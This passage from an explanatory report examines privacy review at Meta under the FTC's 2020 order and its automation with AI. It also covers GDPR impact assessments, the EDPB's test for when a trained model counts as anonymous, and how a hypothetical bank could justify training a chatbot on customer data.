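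| Existing and new safeguards | Staff can't open the photos, and a filter skips pictures of documents |
| Known safeguards that Meta did not adopt, with reasons | Sorting the photos on the phone would avoid the copies, but a phone-sized model makes more mistakes |

Only the last row involves utility. Meta has to give a reason for rejecting a safeguard, but it doesn't have to report how many more mistakes the smaller model makes or how many would be too many.

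The order also does not specify who may stop a launch. It lists rejection as a possible decision, but no clause in the review section gives the reviewers a veto. Meta's own procedure did give its risk assessors one. Allyn and Bond (2025) report in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that updates used to need the assessors' approval before they could reach users.

If Meta launched something against its reviewers' advice, there would still be a record. Each quarter, the responsible privacy officers must send every Privacy Review Statement and a list of all privacy decisions to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and to the outside assessor. Zuckerberg must then certify to the FTC that the privacy programme complies in all material respects. He can rely on summaries and on certificates from staff, so he doesn't have to read the statements himself.

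Meta chooses the assessor, subject to approval by the FTC and by a committee of independent directors. Every two years, the assessor must determine whether Meta has carried out the programme, how effective each part is and where there are gaps. The assessor must cite specific evidence, such as documents, samples and interviews, and may not rely mainly on management's word. The assessor also meets the directors' committee every quarter, partly without management present. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote, instead of the usual majority, to remove a committee member over their privacy work. These are fairly strong protections for the people who check the process, but they don't determine whether a particular product is ready.

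### The first assessment and a stricter proposal

The consulting firm Protiviti made the first assessment, which covered the six months to April 2021. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti considered the framework "appropriately comprehensive" but found "substantial" shortfalls. Some gaps are to be expected in a programme that had just started, but it is hard to judge how serious these were because the FTC blacked out further details when it quoted Protiviti's report in 2023 (Insurance Journal, 2023).

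The FTC cited those gaps in May 2023 when it proposed a stricter order, alleging that Meta had failed to comply fully with the 2020 order. It also raised older problems with Messenger Kids, a chat app in which children were supposed to talk only to contacts their parents had approved. In 2018 and 2019, coding errors let some children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Because the fault was in the code, a reviewer reading the plans would probably have approved the safeguard, and finding the fault would have required a test.

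The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would make the review more demanding. Meta would have to explain why a product needs each type of data and can't keep it for a shorter time. It would have to set criteria for judging whether each safeguard works, apply them within 60 days of launch, and add any missing safeguards within 90 days. It would also have to list product changes that skipped the review and explain why they did. This is closer to a verification gate, although users would already have the product when Meta tested its safeguards.

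The FTC's announcement of the proposal included a much stronger measure, which would bar Meta from releasing anything new until the assessor had confirmed in writing that the whole privacy programme complied and had no material gaps. This would let an outsider stop a launch, but a gap in one part of the programme would also hold up harmless products elsewhere.

Meta disputes the FTC's power to reopen the settlement, and the 2020 order remains in force. The FTC upheld its own authority in the *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024). In May 2025, an appeals court ruled that a federal district court could hear Meta's challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) reports that the government asked the district court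 in April 2026 to let the FTC proceed. Meta responded that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

### Automating the review

Internal documents that Allyn and Bond obtained in 2025 described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments, which also cover harm to minors and the spread of false content. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would verify before launch that it had met those requirements. People would no longer review projects by default, but they would still review some, such as those with new risks.

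Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, areas that are difficult to call low-risk as a whole.

In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 employees in its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, explained the cuts by saying that technology could now handle routine processes, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). The cut is small compared with the 3,000 people who focus mainly on privacy, a figure from Meta's undated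 *Privacy Progress Update*, but reviewers are a particularly important part of that group.

In March, Protti (2026) announced in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta's privacy review had become a broader Risk Review built around AI. The system fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans product proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases, AI does a "first pass" and experts double-check it for accuracy. This seems to involve people more than the instant decisions of 2025 did, but Protti doesn't say whether experts check every review or only a sample.

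The first argument for automation is the number of reviews. Meta conducts tens of thousands a year, and Protti writes that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before one could start. Software can apply the same rule to every product and keep track of hundreds of changing data protection laws. Scanning code may also catch faults like those in Messenger Kids, which a review of documents would miss. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that a company needs more AI to make reviews both fast and good, but that people should still check the systems.

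Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned against pushing it too far. Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, by the US privacy campaign group EPIC, argues that reviewers need expertise from several fields and an understanding of who will use a product and who else it will affect.

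New risks are the hardest for a questionnaire to catch, because its designers can't ask about a harm they haven't thought of, and a team may not realise that its project is unusual. A human reviewer can ask an unplanned question and keep objecting when the answer is poor. Consistency also has a drawback, because if the system wrongly approves one kind of feature, it will approve that feature in every product.

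Protti reports "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates for the old or the new system. An audit could estimate them. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year and 270 of them (1%) miss a serious risk. Experts who re-examined 500 random reviews would expect to find about 5 of these mistakes, from which they could estimate that the true rate was between about 0.3% and 2.3%. That estimate would be useful for comparing the automated system with human reviewers, but about 265 mistakes would remain in Meta's products.

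The 2020 order probably permits automation in principle. Its review clause doesn't require a person to conduct the review, and another clause requires Meta to adjust its programme in light of more efficient methods of controlling risk. The assessor would have to judge whether the automated reviews work. According to the internal documents, decisions for users in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, where different law applies.

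### Assessing the risk before processing begins

The EU's GDPR places its duties mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. From the time it chooses how to process the data, the controller must build in measures that implement principles such as data minimisation. It may take account of the available technology, the cost and the risk. By default, it must process only the data necessary for each purpose, which also limits how long it keeps the data and who can see it.

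Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This includes large-scale use of health data, so a hospital chatbot with access to patient records would almost certainly need one. The assessment must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address them. The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate ask the people affected for their views.

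SMART+ includes this assessment in its first phase, but the version required by law can lead to a binding decision. Under Article 36, a controller that finds a high risk it can't sufficiently reduce must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing. The consultation depends on the controller's own findings, so a company that underestimates the risk may never contact the regulator, a weakness similar to that of Meta's questionnaire.

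### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If a finished model is anonymous, its developer can distribute it without treating it as personal data. The regulation would still cover the training and any personal data that users type into the model.

In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of Europe's national privacy regulators, when a model trained on personal data meets that standard. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that such models are not always anonymous and that regulators must examine each case. Even if a model's parameters contain nothing that looks like a name or an address, someone may still be able to recover personal data from them.

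For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely for every person whose data went into the training:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident

The EDPB permits only an "insignificant" likelihood and gives no number. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and other information an attacker might have. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

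The test applies to each person, which makes it much stricter than a test of average risk. If a developer trains a model on data from 200,000 people and an attacker can recover the data of 1 person in 100,000, the average risk is tiny, but the likelihood is not insignificant for the two people whose data the attacker can recover. A developer therefore has to look for the most exposed people, such as those with unusual stories or whose details appear many times.

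VaultGemma would probably have difficulty passing the European test, even though it reproduced no training text when Google tested it. Anyone can download it, and its privacy guarantee is weak for people whose details appear in many training sequences. It can also supply widely repeated facts, presumably including some about famous people. On a literal reading of the European test, those answers are personal data from the training set, even if everyone else in it is safe.

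### Assembling the evidence

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. The EDPB lists kinds of evidence that regulators may consider, none of which is decisive alone. The table applies the list to a hypothetical bank that fine-tunes a support chatbot on conversations with 200,000 customers.

| Part of the file | What the bank might include | A question the regulator could ask |
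|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The DPIA and the data protection officer's advice | Did the bank follow the advice? |
| Choice of sources | Support chats from the past two years, without complaints about debt | Why two years instead of one? |
| Data preparation | Software removes names and account numbers | Can a customer's story still identify them? |
| Training method | DP-SGD with a budget covering everything from one customer, and measures against overfitting | Does the budget include tuning? |
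| Output controls | A filter blocks account numbers in answers | What could someone with the model file extract without the filter? |
| Analysis of the design | An outside review of the code and the training records | Did the final training run use the reviewed code? |
| Attack tests | Who ran them, when and how, with all the results | Which known attacks are missing? |
| Notes for users of the model | The remaining risks and the conditions for safe use | Do these match the test results? |

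The bank should also include its threat model and the ratio of training data to model parameters, since a large model trained on little data may memorise more of it. The EDPB mentions several attacks to test for, including membership inference, repetition of training text and several ways of reconstructing data. It cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance to that attack only, a limitation that also applied to Mivule's experiment.

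The anonymity claim can fail because of poor records, even if nobody has extracted any personal data. If a regulator can't confirm from the file that the protections were effective, it may conclude that the bank has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, from an association of privacy professionals, advises organisations to set up a regular procedure for assessing anonymity. The bank would do well to start before training, because it can't later insert invented customers into the training data or recover settings that nobody saved.

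The French regulator, the CNIL, is trying to make this testing more uniform. In June 2025 it announced PANAME, a project with France's cybersecurity agency, a government centre for digital expertise and academic researchers. The partners planned to spend 18 months developing a software library, at least partly open-source, for testing whether models reveal personal data. Shared tests would let regulators compare results from different companies, but someone would still have to decide which result counts as "insignificant".

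### Where usefulness counts

Anonymity concerns only what the model reveals, so a useless model can pass. Usefulness matters when the bank has to justify using its customers' data at all. One possible legal basis is legitimate interest, which has three conditions. The bank needs a lawful, clearly defined and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and customers' interests and rights must not override it. The EDPB gives a conversational assistant for users as an example of an interest that may qualify. (For patient records, a hospital would also need one of the GDPR's specific exceptions for health data.)

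Assessing necessity requires a comparison. Suppose the bank tests three versions of its chatbot on 500 questions. The original model answers 78% correctly, a version trained on invented conversations 88%, and a version trained on real ones 90%. Training helps, but only the last two percentage points required real customers' conversations, so the bank has to justify using them for that gain alone. With 500 questions, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

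Even if the gap is real, it may not be enough under the EDPB's guidance. In the main text, the EDPB tells regulators to consider less intrusive alternatives that achieve the purpose "just as effectively". By that wording, a worse chatbot might not count as an alternative. But in a footnote, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the EU's top court, who argued in 2008 that an alternative need only "perform adequately". By that standard, 88% may well be good enough, in which case the bank should use the invented conversations.

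The bank also has to make this comparison with the protected version of its model. If DP-SGD lowers the accuracy of the version trained on real conversations from 90% to 88%, the bank loses its reason for using them. But the EDPB accepts that technical protections can help meet the necessity condition even when they don't make the model anonymous, so a bank that gains clearly in accuracy from real conversations would still have good reason to use DP-SGD.

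If the processing is necessary, the bank must weigh its interest against the effects on customers. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the sensitivity and amount of data, the possible harm and its likelihood, any benefits to customers, and what they could reasonably expect. Someone who reported a stolen card in a chat may not have expected the bank to train a model on the conversation. The bank could improve its case with protections the law does not require. For example, customers already have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, but the bank could let them opt out before training without giving a reason.

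Regulators have no formula for this balance, so two of them could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. Still, the bank has to state what the model is for and show that personal data makes it better at that task. The FTC's 2020 order does not require Meta to do either.

The legal basis can also affect companies that did not train the model. If the bank buys a model that still contains personal data, it must make an appropriate check that the developer did not obtain or use the data unlawfully. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators therefore have a strong reason to examine claims of anonymity closely, because developers have a strong incentive to make them.

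In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, still subject to a balancing test. Another would replace national lists of processing that requires a DPIA with common EU lists and a standard template. The Commission also proposed that information would not be personal data for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. This could make it easier to claim that a model is anonymous, because the EDPB's test covers what anyone might reasonably do with the model. The European Parliament and the member states can amend or reject such proposals, so a developer should prepare its file under the adopted text.
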